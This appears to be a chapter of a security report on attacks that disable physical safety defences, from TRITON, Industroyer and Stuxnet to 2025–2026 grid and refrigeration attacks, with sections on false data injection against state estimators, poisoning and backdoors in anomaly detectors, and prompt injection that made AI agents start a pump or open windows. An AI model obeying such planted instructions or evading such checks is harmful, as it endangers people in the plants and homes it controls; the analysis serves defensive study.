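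It is unclear how the switch was left at PROGRAM. Perhaps staff had not turned it back after maintenance. Idaho National Laboratory writes that the attackers set it, but neither the FBI nor Cisco mentions this, and it seems doubtful. Someone has to stand at the cabinet to turn the key, and the rest of the account describes a remote intrusion. The malware also checked the controller's mode before installing itself, which attackers who had just turned the key would have had little reason to do.

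The key could stop the attackers only from installing the hidden program. Cisco explains that once the program was in the controller's memory, they could send it commands whatever the key's position. Turning the key back to RUN would not have stopped them, though it would have looked like a remedy. A restart would have cleared the program from memory, but plants almost never restart their safety controllers.

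Alarms in the control room at Petro Rabigh showed that the controllers were in program mode, but operators dismissed them because procedures required them to acknowledge the alarms only once a day. The FBI now advises plants to display an alarm whenever a controller's key is in the PROGRAM position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advises this, and says staff should remove the key and secure it. An alarm helps only if someone is required to find out why the controller is in program mode. Petro Rabigh had such an alarm and it made no difference, so removing the key looks like the more valuable measure.

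Schneider Electric fixed the flaw in a version of the controller released in June 2018. Older versions were still in use when the FBI issued its warning in 2022.

### Industroyer and the return of the current

Protective relays, like the one Booz Allen's AI model came across in its test plant, cut the current before a fault can burn out a line or a transformer. They were among the targets of a real attack in December 2016.

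Attackers with links to Russia cut the power in the Kyiv region for just over an hour, using malware called Industroyer or CrashOverride. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes one main part that opened circuit breakers through remote terminal units, the small controllers at substations, and another that deleted configuration files to slow recovery. The attackers also had a tool that exploited a known flaw in Siemens protective relays to make them stop responding.

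The one-hour blackout in Kyiv looked less effective than an attack on Ukraine's grid a year earlier, which had caused outages of up to six hours. Dragos suggested in an early analysis that the attack on the Kyiv substation might have been a proof of concept. Dragos researcher Joe Slowik later argued that the blackout was only the first stage and that the relays were the real target.

His argument depends on the order of events. The attackers first open the breakers, which cuts power to the lines, and wipe files that the operators need for the recovery. Then they disable the relays. This has no visible effect at first, because a line that carries no current needs no protection against too much of it. But when the operators hurry to restore the power, they send it into equipment whose relays no longer work. A surge could then damage the equipment, and the outage could last for months while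 the company repaired or replaced it.

This is an inference from the tools, since no plan of the attackers has become public, but it is a good one. Disabling a relay adds almost nothing to a blackout that the breakers have already caused, so the relay tool makes most sense if its developers were thinking about what would happen when the power returned. The proof-of-concept reading is harder to exclude, because attackers who only wanted to try everything they had built might have left much the same traces.

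The attack did less harm than it could have mainly because the attackers made mistakes. Coding errors stopped the relay tool from working, and the attackers reached fewer of the operator's control systems than they had intended. Slowik acknowledges that other safeguards in the grid might have prevented physical damage even if the tool had worked. AI does not appear in any of these accounts.

An attacker could do the same at the chemical store by stopping the pump, quietly disabling the SIS and waiting for the morning shift to start filling drums again. Staff would find the problem before filling resumed if they tested the SIS after any unexplained stop.

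### Poland, December 2025

Nine years later, attackers did disable protective relays. On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, they attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

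The relays were in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. In two cases the attackers logged in to them with a factory-set password and deleted files that the relays needed to run, so the relays shut down and would not restart. The Industroyer tool had relied on a software flaw instead, and failed. Setting up the relays as the manufacturer recommended would have automatically disabled the account the attackers used.

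The attackers entered the substations through remote-access devices. Every affected site had one that faced the Internet and accepted a password without a second check, such as a code from a phone. Operators in the sector often use the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given access to many of them.

The farms kept generating electricity, but they lost contact with the grid operators and nobody could control the substations remotely, because the attackers had also wrecked the remote terminal units. CERT Polska believes that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, but even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The small size of the targets was therefore the main limit on harm to the public. At the two sites with disabled relays, a short circuit could still have damaged equipment until some other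 protection cut the current. The attackers don't seem to have followed the plan that Slowik described, because the farms never lost power and there was no dangerous restart to wait for.

At the larger heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, security software detected and blocked the attackers' data-wiping program. The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the investigation there, which took more than three months.

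The attackers reached the smaller plant from one of the wind farms. Both sites had a device on a private mobile network that the grid operator managed, and its settings let any device contact any other. The plant's device was a controller that still had its factory password. After a week of exploring, the attackers switched several PLCs to stop mode and set new passwords so that staff could not restart them. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

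This was an attack on ordinary control, and CERT Polska does not report that any safety function failed. The operators limited the harm by resetting the PLCs to their factory state and loading the control programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. They began at about 7:30 a.m., and the attackers remained in the network until after 10. The reset also erased the PLCs' logs, which made the later investigation harder.

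Maintenance was going on at the plant that day, so the staff at first assumed that a contractor's engineers had caused the stoppage by mistake, and they reported it for information only. CERT Polska treated the stoppage as a possible attack because it knew of the other incidents. Petro Rabigh had misjudged an attack in a similar way in June 2017, which gave its attackers two more months.

CERT Polska points to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, as the attacker, while other firms suggest Sandworm, another group with Russian links, according to Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*.

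It is also hard to tell whether AI played a part. CERT Polska found that the attackers had automated at least some of the destruction in the substations. The attack went through the devices in order of network address and stopped after a failure. A simple script behaves this way, whereas an AI agent would probably have tried something else. But we can't tell from this whether a person or a language model wrote the script.

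### The jail in Bernalillo County

Criminals can disable a physical defence without targeting it. In January 2022, ransomware hit the computer systems of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, and the county's jail lost its security cameras and automatic door controls.

Losing the cameras and losing the remote door controls made each other worse. Without them, guards have to walk the corridors to check them and unlock each door with a key. The jail kept the prisoners locked in their cells, which limited the risk of violence and escape but made conditions worse for the prisoners.

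A cell door poses a harder problem than the chemical store's door because it cannot have a push bar on the inside. If its lock stays shut when the electronics fail, the prisoner depends on a guard arriving in time with a key. Mechanical keys were therefore the backup for the doors, but the cameras had no comparable backup except more guards on foot. AI had no known role.

### Refrigeration, 2026

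An industrial freezer has modest defences. It has limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature, and alerts that call someone when a reading exceeds them. In May 2026, attackers got past both at a large food production plant in Israel. KJZZ's *A new cold war*, an NPR report from November 2026, describes the attack in detail, relying mostly on Omri Segev Moyal, whose company Profero responded to it.

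Attackers broke into the controllers that managed and monitored a company's freezers. Overnight they changed the safety limits, opened valves, turned off the alerts, changed the passwords and destroyed evidence. In the morning the office printers produced threatening messages, and employees found data-wiping software on the company's computers. An engineer then smelled smoke, and by that point the compressors had run until they were beyond repair and the food had spoiled. Production stopped for more than a week while the company waited for parts from abroad.

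Very little reduced the harm in this attack. The limits and alerts failed together, apparently because both were settings in controllers the attackers had taken over, so this was a common-cause failure. A battery-powered thermometer with its own alarm might have saved some of the food, but it would not have saved the compressors.

Moyal believes AI helped the attackers. He says they went very quickly from playing with the system to understanding its configuration, then tried one configuration after another until the compressors failed. "It wasn't human," he said of the number they tried in a short time. Trying many configurations quickly is weak evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can try hundreds of settings in a night. How fast they learned the system is better evidence, though a refrigeration engineer with the right manual might have learned it as fast. Moyal's view deserves weight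 because he has seen the forensic data and outsiders haven't, but for now it is one investigator's judgement.

By Moyal's account, the intruders learned how to ruin the compressor by trial and error, whereas Help Net Security used what appears to be the same attack as an example of intruders who already knew exactly how. His version is much closer to the behaviour of the AI agents in *PLCBench*, which changed a value, watched the process and changed it again. If he is right, an attacker's ignorance gives little protection even to a plant whose weak points are not obvious, as long as the attacker can keep trying.

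Moyal is confident that the attackers were Iranian military hackers who use the name Cyber Isnaad Front. The group later released a propaganda video about its attacks in Israel, which suggests that spreading fear was part of the aim.

Similar disruptions followed elsewhere. In August, refrigeration may have failed at several grocery stores on US military bases; one blogger counted at least nine. The Pentagon has not said whether hackers were responsible, but two former officials told NPR that investigators are treating the outages as a cyberattack. On 12 October attackers hit French supermarkets, and in early November they hit food stores in six more European countries, from small markets to IKEA.

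According to the retailers, the attackers in France targeted 150 to 200 Intermarché stores and nearly 100 Coopérative U stores, or roughly 250 to 300 in total. Counts that seem to conflict may cover one chain or both. The number of stores that had to throw food away could be smaller than the number targeted.

The French blood service fared better because alarms alerted its staff in time. Blood is harder to replace than groceries, and Josh Corman, a former CISA official, warns that later attacks could target temperature-sensitive drugs and laboratory materials. An alarm that still works after someone tampers with the cooling gives staff time to move such goods, time that the Israeli plant didn't have. KJZZ reports that attackers with access to AI are breaking into ageing equipment around the world, but gives no specific evidence that AI was used in the French cases.

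### Caracas and the disputed radar

On 3 January 2026, US forces flew into Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. They had to get past air defences that Russia and China had reportedly supplied. According to some reports, American cyber operators interfered with the radar, which would make this a rare public case of hacking against an automated military defence.

Officials have said little. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies had begun "layering different effects" to create a pathway for the aircraft. President Trump said that the lights of Caracas had gone off because of "a certain expertise". Neither man said what Cyber Command did, and Trump was referring to the electricity supply. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes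 that cyber operators may have gathered intelligence, disrupted something or done both.

Several other things could have blinded the radar. The United States had Growler aircraft, which can jam radar with interference. It also used graphite bombs, which are designed to disable electrical grids, and a radar without backup power stops working when the grid fails. Strikes on the radar sites would have had the same effect. The equipment's condition before the raid is unclear, so it may already not have been working properly.

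The cause of Venezuela's 2019 blackout is also disputed. When much of the country lost power, Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but most experts blamed decay and a fire that had destroyed transmission lines. Venezuela gets about 70 to 80% of its electricity from one dam, and its grid has been failing for years. A grid in that state can fail without a sophisticated attack, so it is hard to infer the cause from the failure alone.

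Hurel also doubts that hacking was the best tool, because bombing is more certain and using secret access to a network for one night risks losing that access for good. But cyber operations could have caused confusion in the first minutes or served as a backup if jamming and bombs didn't fully disable the air defences. She thinks the United States almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks beforehand, which makes interference with the radar possible but doesn't show that it happened. Even if hackers did cause the blackout, she argues, the raid depended on disabling the air defences, which jamming or bombs could have done without cutting the power.

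The air defences failed to activate and did not prevent the raid, though it is uncertain why they failed. There is no public evidence that AI controlled the radar or helped to disable it.

### Comparing the cases

Two of the attacks were nearly recorded as something else. Engineers attributed the first TRITON shutdown to a mechanical fault, and the smaller Polish plant blamed a contractor. TRITON was discovered only because it had bugs. If an attack disabled a defence without visible effects, and the plant then had no emergency, it might never be discovered. The public record therefore probably contains too many attacks that were easy to notice or went wrong, and it is a poor guide to how often attackers succeed in disabling a defence.

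| Case | Defence | How attackers reached it | What happened | What limited the harm | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRITON, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Safety instrumented system | Office network, then the safety engineering workstation | Reprogrammed controllers shut the plant down twice | A bug in the malware and the controllers' self-checks | None reported |
| Industroyer, Ukraine, 2016 | Protective relays | Malware in the grid operator's control systems | Power cut of about an hour; the relays kept working | Coding errors; fewer systems reached than intended | None reported |
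| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Protective relays, in two cases | Remote access without a second check, factory-set passwords | Relays disabled, remote control lost, generation unaffected | Small share of the national supply | Scripted damage; role of AI unclear |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | None directly; ordinary PLCs | Private mobile network shared with a wind farm | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Quick recovery from backups | None reported |
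| Bernalillo County jail, 2022 | Cameras and automatic doors | Ransomware in the county's systems | Cameras and door automation lost | Mechanical keys, prisoners confined to cells | None reported |
| Israeli food plant, 2026 | Safety limits and alerts on freezers | Takeover of the freezer controllers | Compressors destroyed, food spoiled | Very little | Likely, according to the responder |
| French supermarkets, 2026 | Food refrigeration | Refrigeration controllers; details not public | About 250 to 300 stores targeted | Not established | Not established |
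| French blood service, 2026 | Cold storage and its alarms | Not established | Alarms worked | Staff reacted in time | Not established |
| Caracas, 2026 | Air-defence radar | Disputed: jamming, physical damage, perhaps hacking | Air defences did not stop the raid | Nothing evident | None reported |

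## False sensor readings and tampered models

TRITON's developers tried to change the program of a safety system. An attacker can also leave the program alone and falsify the readings it uses, which engineers call false data injection. If the chemical store's detectors report 4% vapour while the air holds 30%, the fan's PLC slows the fan, as it should at 4%. Someone who inspected the PLC would find nothing wrong.

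If an AI interprets the sensor readings, an attacker can also tamper with the model so that it produces the wrong conclusion from accurate readings. The evidence for this comes from experiments. The best-known case of falsified readings happened at a real plant that did not use AI.

### Stuxnet's 21 seconds

The Stuxnet malware targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where conventional Siemens controllers ran the centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two separate attacks from the malware's code and what was known about the plant.

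The earlier attack targeted a defence called the Cascade Protection System. Iran's centrifuges broke often, so this system closed valves around any centrifuge that vibrated and let the others keep running. Closing off several centrifuges in a group raised the gas pressure in the rest of that group, so each group had an exhaust valve that opened when a sensor measured too much pressure.

Stuxnet recorded the sensor values entering the controller for 21 seconds, then played them back in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The operators' screens and the alarm software received the recording. The plant's control program also kept running on the recorded values, but its commands no longer reached the valves.

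The exhaust valves were harder to defeat because small separate controllers operated them. Langner believes, but is not certain, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure counted as normal. The same method worked on the plant's other pressure sensors because they were the same product and used the same logic. Having more of them gave no extra protection, which makes this another common-cause failure.

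Stuxnet's later attack, from 2009, raised the speed of the centrifuges from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Many accounts say that Stuxnet replayed recorded values here as well, but Langner found that it only suspended the control program. Any screen that showed the speed would have kept displaying the last value from before the attack. Staff in the hall could have heard 164 rotors slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

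It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes a major problem in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. The problem directly affected at least 11 cascades, which are linked groups of centrifuges. But up to 10% of the centrifuges failed in an ordinary year, so Stuxnet's share of the damage can only be inferred. The frequent failures probably also helped hide the attack. Langner thinks the pressure attack was meant to wear rotors out early, because breaking hundreds at once would have led Iran's engineers to the cause.

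### Why consistent false readings pass the check

Many plants have more sensors than they strictly need, so software can check whether the readings agree. Power grids use a standard version of this check, which starts from the equation

z = Hx + e

Here x is the unknown state of the process, z is the list of readings, and e is the small error in each reading. The matrix H gives the reading each sensor should show for any state. The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and the readings expected from the estimate. If the residual is larger than a set limit, the software reports that at least one reading is bad.

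Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past this check. The attacker picks some change in the state, c, and adds Hc to the readings. This is exactly how the readings would change if the process really had moved by c. The estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

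The two Hc terms cancel, leaving the residual unchanged, so the false readings pass the check if the true ones did, however large c is. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) points out that the check catches such an attack no more often than it raises false alarms on true readings.

Suppose the store has three gas detectors side by side, each with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. All three should show the same concentration, so H is a column of three ones and the best estimate is the average of their readings. The software sums the squares of the three residuals and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 6, which would happen by chance in about one check in 20.

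| Situation | Readings (%) | Average | Residuals | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 29, 30, 31 | 30 | −1, 0, +1 | 2 |
| Attacker lowers all three by 26 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | −1, 0, +1 | 2 |
| Attacker can't reach the third | 3, 4, 31 | 12.7 | −9.7, −8.7, +18.3 | 505 |

When the attacker lowers all three readings, the check passes, and the fan slows because 4% is below the 10% target. If even one detector is out of the attacker's reach, its reading exposes the shift. The attacker could still lower the other two readings by about 1.3 points without causing an alarm, but this would lower the average by less than one point.

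Operators can learn from this kind of alarm that the detectors disagree, but not which one is wrong. The accurate detector has the largest residual in the table. Liu and colleagues describe older methods that discard the reading with the largest residual, which here would leave 3% and 4% and slow the fan again. A majority vote would have the same result. Acting on the highest reading is safer for gas, although an attacker who controls one detector could then start the fan at any time.

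The same algebra works on much larger systems. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed to alter only 10 to put a chosen error into one quantity. The attacker had to know the grid's current layout, which changes often, and have access to the meters or the data they send. The calculations used a simplified, linear model of the grid.

Later work has relaxed some of these requirements. Xiao and Weng (2026) show in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that the problem remains with the full nonlinear equations. In simulations of grids with 14 to 200 connection points, they built convincing false readings from past measurements and the general form of the physics, without the details of the particular grid. An attacker must still be able to change the readings, so protecting access to them remains worthwhile. Replaying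 recorded readings takes even less knowledge, because the plant produced those values and they already agree with one another.

### Misleading a learned detector

Some plants use machine learning to detect attacks and faults. An anomaly detector is trained on data from normal operation and raises an alarm when new readings differ too much from that data. An attacker may try to evade it with an adversarial input, which is altered so that the model misclassifies it.

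*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with such detectors. In one, on a water treatment testbed, researchers hid real attacks by altering an average of about three of 12 sensors. In another, replayed recordings worked poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings. Carefully calculated changes therefore require access to far fewer sensors than replayed recordings, and protecting a few sensors may not stop them. Both experiments assumed that the attacker could already rewrite sensor values.

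An attacker may be able to mislead a camera system without entering the network, by changing the scene in front of the camera. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, describes patterns and rearranged objects that mislead a model. These can keep working after a software update because the update doesn't change the scene. At the store, someone at the fence might carry a printed pattern that stops the camera software from detecting them. A guard watching the screen would probably still see them.

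Such an attack can be hard to distinguish from an accident. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms* that a hostile laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same failure in a laser distance sensor. A defence against only one of these causes would leave the sensor vulnerable to the other.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a detector before anyone switches it on. If readings from an attack get into its training data as examples of normal operation, the detector learns to accept them. Doing this deliberately is called poisoning, but careless record-keeping has the same effect. Suppose the store's vapour stays at 35% for a month because someone has raised the fan's target. If the supplier then retrains the AI supervisor on that month's records, it will treat 35% as normal.

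*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 11 detectors, using recordings from SWaT, a water treatment testbed. The testbed ran normally for seven days, and researchers then attacked it 36 times over four days (*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, 2025). One attack falsified a level sensor to make a tank overflow. AI was only the detector in these tests and did not control any equipment.

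Ozbek and colleagues trained each detector on normal readings, then retrained it after adding between one and ten attack readings for every hundred normal ones. In other runs they chose the attack readings that looked most like normal ones, or added random noise to some normal readings. They always used untampered data to set the alarm threshold and measure the results. The F1 score in the table combines the share of alarms that were real with the share of attack readings the detector caught, and a perfect detector scores 1.

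| Detector, by what it examines | F1 with clean training | Attack readings missed with clean training | Largest drop in F1 after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of readings (LSTM-AE, a neural network) | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Density of nearby readings (LOF) | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Angles to nearby readings (ABOD) | 0.87 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Distance to nearby readings (KNN) | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
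| A boundary around normal readings (SVM) | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| The main patterns of variation (PCA) | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| The usual range of each sensor (HBOS) | 0.77 | 34% | 0.01 |
| How easily a reading separates from the rest (IForest) | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

Of the detectors tested, the four that scored best on clean data were also the most fragile. One randomly chosen attack reading per hundred normal ones cut their scores to between 0.31 and 0.44. In the worst conditions, the three that compare nearby readings missed more than 70% of the attack readings. Adding noise to normal readings did little harm, but the researchers tried only one strength of noise.

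A company that chose a detector only by its score with clean training data would therefore have picked one that was vulnerable to tampering. PCA, one of the sturdier detectors, lost almost no performance to tampering, but it missed nearly a third of the attack readings even with clean training data.

The experiment may overstate the harm to the fragile detectors. For most of them, the researchers split the recordings at random, so a reading added to the training data could come from the same attack as a test reading, perhaps only moments apart. A detector that compares nearby readings would find a close match and accept the test reading as normal. An attacker preparing a specific attack might be able to plant such a match, but a stray record of some older attack would probably do less damage. The study also used a single testbed.

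The plant can protect the training data by keeping an original copy, logging every change and removing data recorded while a defence was bypassed. It should also keep some known attacks out of training and test every new version of the model on them, because testing only on normal readings wouldn't reveal that the model had stopped recognising an attack.

### Hidden triggers

Poisoning can also plant a hidden trigger, often called a backdoor. Ma and colleagues explain that the model works normally until it meets a particular input or feature of its surroundings, and then does what the attacker wants. In the store, the supervisor might control the fan correctly for a year but ignore rising vapour whenever a certain symbol appears on a camera.

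Normal tests are unlikely to find a trigger, because the testers don't know what to show the model. For the same reason, a long record of good performance is weak evidence that the model has no trigger. The operators at Yokkaichi reviewed their AI's recommendations for six months. That is a sensible way to find ordinary errors, but it would reveal a trigger only if the trigger occurred in that time. None of the recorded attacks on facilities described so far used a trigger. For now, the practical protection is to control who can supply or change the model and to limit what it can do.

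### Sensors the attacker can't reach

The gas example suggests protecting a few sensors very well rather than adding more of the same kind. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) treats this as a planning problem for power grids. The aim is to find the smallest set of meters the operator can secure so that an attacker can't falsify the chosen quantities without the check detecting it.

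Sensors also help more if they measure different physical effects. The store could put a scale under the open drum, because the drum gets lighter as solvent evaporates. An airflow switch in the duct would show whether the fan is moving air. An attacker who falsified the gas readings would then have to falsify the weight and airflow readings to match.

Different sensors give little protection, however, if all their signals pass through one controller. At Natanz, an intruder inside the controller could replace every value that passed through it. The scale should therefore have its own display or alarm. Extra instruments also need maintenance, and each one increases the chance that readings will disagree even without an attack, so staff need a rule for handling conflicting readings.

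### Checks against the physics of the process

A model can also compare readings with what the process should be doing. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis of Purdue University tested this in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025), using data from PUR-1, a small research reactor with fully digital controls. They created a replay attack like Stuxnet's by replacing readings from the start of an emergency shutdown with 20 seconds of readings from steady operation, repeated five times, so that the reactor still seemed to be at high power.

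Their detector was a neural network trained on normal operation to reproduce each set of readings. A second step identified which signals had caused errors in the reproduction. The researchers falsified between one and six of nine signals and report at least 95% accuracy in identifying how many signals were falsified and how long the attack lasted.

The replays always left three of the nine signals untouched. These showed whether each control rod was moving in, moving out or holding still, and the detector could compare them with the recorded signals. The result is good evidence that a few genuine signals can expose a replay, but it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker replaced all nine. If all nine came from a recording of steady operation, the reactor would probably appear to be running steadily.

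Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) report more than 93% accuracy and less than 1% false positives in a related study on the same reactor, *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*. Their tests included false signs of a shutdown, which could lead operators to react to an event that hadn't happened. Even a 1% false positive rate could be too high in a control room. At that rate, a monitor that made one judgement per second would raise 36 false alarms an hour, unless it combined several judgements before alerting anyone.

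Dahm and colleagues argue that if false data are close enough to the true readings to escape detection, they are also too close to do harm. This is reassuring only if the detector can measure the difference between the false readings and the true ones. It has no access to the true readings, so it can only compare the false ones with its own prediction. In the gas example, every reading was 26 points too low and the check found nothing.

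### Test signals that expose a recording

A controller can make replay harder by adding small, secret, random changes to its commands, a technique called dynamic watermarking. The store's controller might randomly speed up or slow down the fan slightly every minute. Real vapour readings would then respond to the latest changes, which an old recording would not reflect.

In its simplest form, the process follows

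zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + B(uₜ + sₜ) + noise

where zₜ is the current reading, uₜ is the normal command and sₜ is the secret change. A describes how much of the present state carries over to the next step, and B describes the effect of the command. The checker subtracts everything it expects from the new reading:

rₜ₊₁ = zₜ₊₁ − Azₜ − B(uₜ + sₜ)

In normal operation, the residual r contains only noise. During a replay, the checker subtracts the effect of the secret signal sₜ even though the replayed readings don't include it. The residual then contains −Bsₜ, so it is correlated with the secret signal. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) uses this correlation to explain how the method detects replay.

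Without the added signal, the usual statistical check can fail to detect replayed sensor readings. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains that in a stable control system, the residuals under replay come to look like those of normal operation. *DynaMark* (2025) makes the same point about machine tools, where an attacker can choose a recording from the same kind of operation.

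The secret changes keep the fan from running at its best speed. Suppose each one moves the vapour reading by about 0.3 points, while ordinary noise is about 1 point. The checker would need roughly 120 changes to be fairly sure of a replay, which would take two hours at one a minute. The number needed falls with the square of the size of the changes, so doubling their size would cut it to about 30, or half an hour, but the vapour level would fluctuate more. This may be fast enough to catch a thief preparing for the night, but not a sudden spill.

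The method also depends on a good model of the process. Engineers know how to design these signals for linear systems, but *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that extending the designs to nonlinear systems is not straightforward. The signal must also stay secret. An attacker inside the controller, as Stuxnet was, could read each command and, with a good enough model, add the expected response to the false readings.

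Test signals suit equipment that runs all the time, such as the store's ordinary fan. The emergency fan rarely runs, so it has no steady stream of commands to add a test signal to. A technician can instead check the detector and emergency fan by releasing a known amount of test gas at the detector and seeing whether the fan starts.

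## Instructions hidden in what a language model reads

False readings mislead a controller about the state of the process. If the controller contains a language model, an attacker can also try to give it instructions through prompt injection. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the model will read it, not a password or access to the sensors.

In every test described here, AI made the decisions and was the target of the attack. The researchers worked on test benches, in simulators or with their own accounts and devices. None of the recorded facility attacks described earlier used prompt injection.

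### Why a document can act as a command

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a list of available tools and the text of any document the model has opened. The model has no separate input for text whose instructions it should not follow.

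Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 8 December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads people into putting their systems at risk, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. The agency thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because a model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions, as ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports.

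The agency prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged system that an outsider tricks into acting on their behalf. This comparison fits control systems well. A language model only produces text, but that text can include a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that ordinary software carries out. The supplier who writes a delivery note has no authority over the fan in the chemical store, but could influence it through the AI supervisor, which reads the note and has that authority.

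Models often ignore planted instructions, but not reliably. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which an agent built on GPT-4 followed the planted instructions about a quarter of the time, and more often when the attacker reinforced them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

### From a PDF to a pump

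The most direct industrial example is a test-bench experiment from 2025. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, by the pseudonymous blogger veganmosfet, describes connecting Claude to a home-made imitation of WinCC, a supervisory system that Siemens sells to plants. The connection used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give AI models tools, and a freely available program that let Claude read and change the plant's values.

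In the scenario, an engineer asks Claude to summarise an email with a PDF attached. The PDF looks like a request for a salary review but also contains a sentence in tiny white letters on a white background. The engineer can't see this sentence, but the model receives it with the rest of the text. Claude answered with an ordinary summary, followed by a tool call that set the pump's value to "on". The linking program carried out the call, and the pump in the mock-up started.

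The program would normally have required the engineer's approval for the call, but in the scenario the engineer had tired of approval requests and clicked "always accept". According to the blogger, the linking program had no bug and carried out the model's call as its designers had intended.

The demonstration shows that the chain can work, but it doesn't include a success rate. No real plant was involved, and the damaged machines in the blogger's story are invented. A real controller might also have had an interlock that prevented the pump from starting.

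*Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, a blog post by veganmosfet, tested six models, from a small one that runs on a laptop to GPT-5, in a second mock-up. This time the hidden text was on a web page. All six models switched the pump on, although their standing instructions told them to prefer read-only commands and the tool's description warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. One hidden text worked on the four open models, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 needed different texts, and GPT-5 took noticeably more effort. The agent had no approval step, and the post doesn't report how many attempts failed.

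The blogger also recorded the exact input one model received when the user asked for a list of the plant's values. Markers showed where the tool's answer began and ended, but the answer was inside a turn labelled as the user's. A web page the agent fetched with a tool would probably arrive the same way. Such markers can help a model that has been trained to take them into account, but it could still treat the text between them as a request.

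### The calendar invitation

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant, a commercial product, using their own accounts. They sent a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user then thanked it, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. Opening a window is the closest any of these tests came to disabling a defence, since a closed window keeps burglars out.

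Google had already divided Gemini into specialised agents. Each agent kept its working text private, and only a central model, the orchestrator, could start another agent. But the calendar agent's answer to the orchestrator included the title of the invitation, and the orchestrator then started the home agent.

The paper lists 14 attack scenarios. Some made Gemini abuse the user, delete appointments, reveal the user's location, start a video call or send email subjects to an outside server. Not all 14 were new demonstrations. The researchers relied on someone else's earlier work for the planting of false information in Gemini's long-term memory, and they describe a self-spreading worm only as an extension of the email theft.

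The paper rates each scenario with a method adapted from a car industry cybersecurity standard. A scenario's impact is the worst of its four grades, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and what the victim has to do. Most of the attacks needed only a laptop, a graduate's computer skills, the victim's email address and for the victim to ask Gemini an everyday question. On the paper's definitions, the scores for such an attack average 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely".

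The open window came out as a critical risk, and the boiler and lights as high. The window's rating comes from privacy, because someone could photograph the resident through it. The researchers graded its effect on safety, including burglary, one step lower, and on that grade alone the risk would have been "very high". Ten of the 14 scenarios were high or worse. (The paper says 73%, which doesn't quite match ten out of 14, so it may have counted one attack twice.)

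After the researchers told Google in February 2025, the company required confirmation for more kinds of sensitive action, improved its handling of suspicious links and added a classifier for malicious instructions. Google reports that it reran the original attacks and many variations, and that its defences stopped them. It called the scenarios theoretical in its statement, although the researchers had filmed them.

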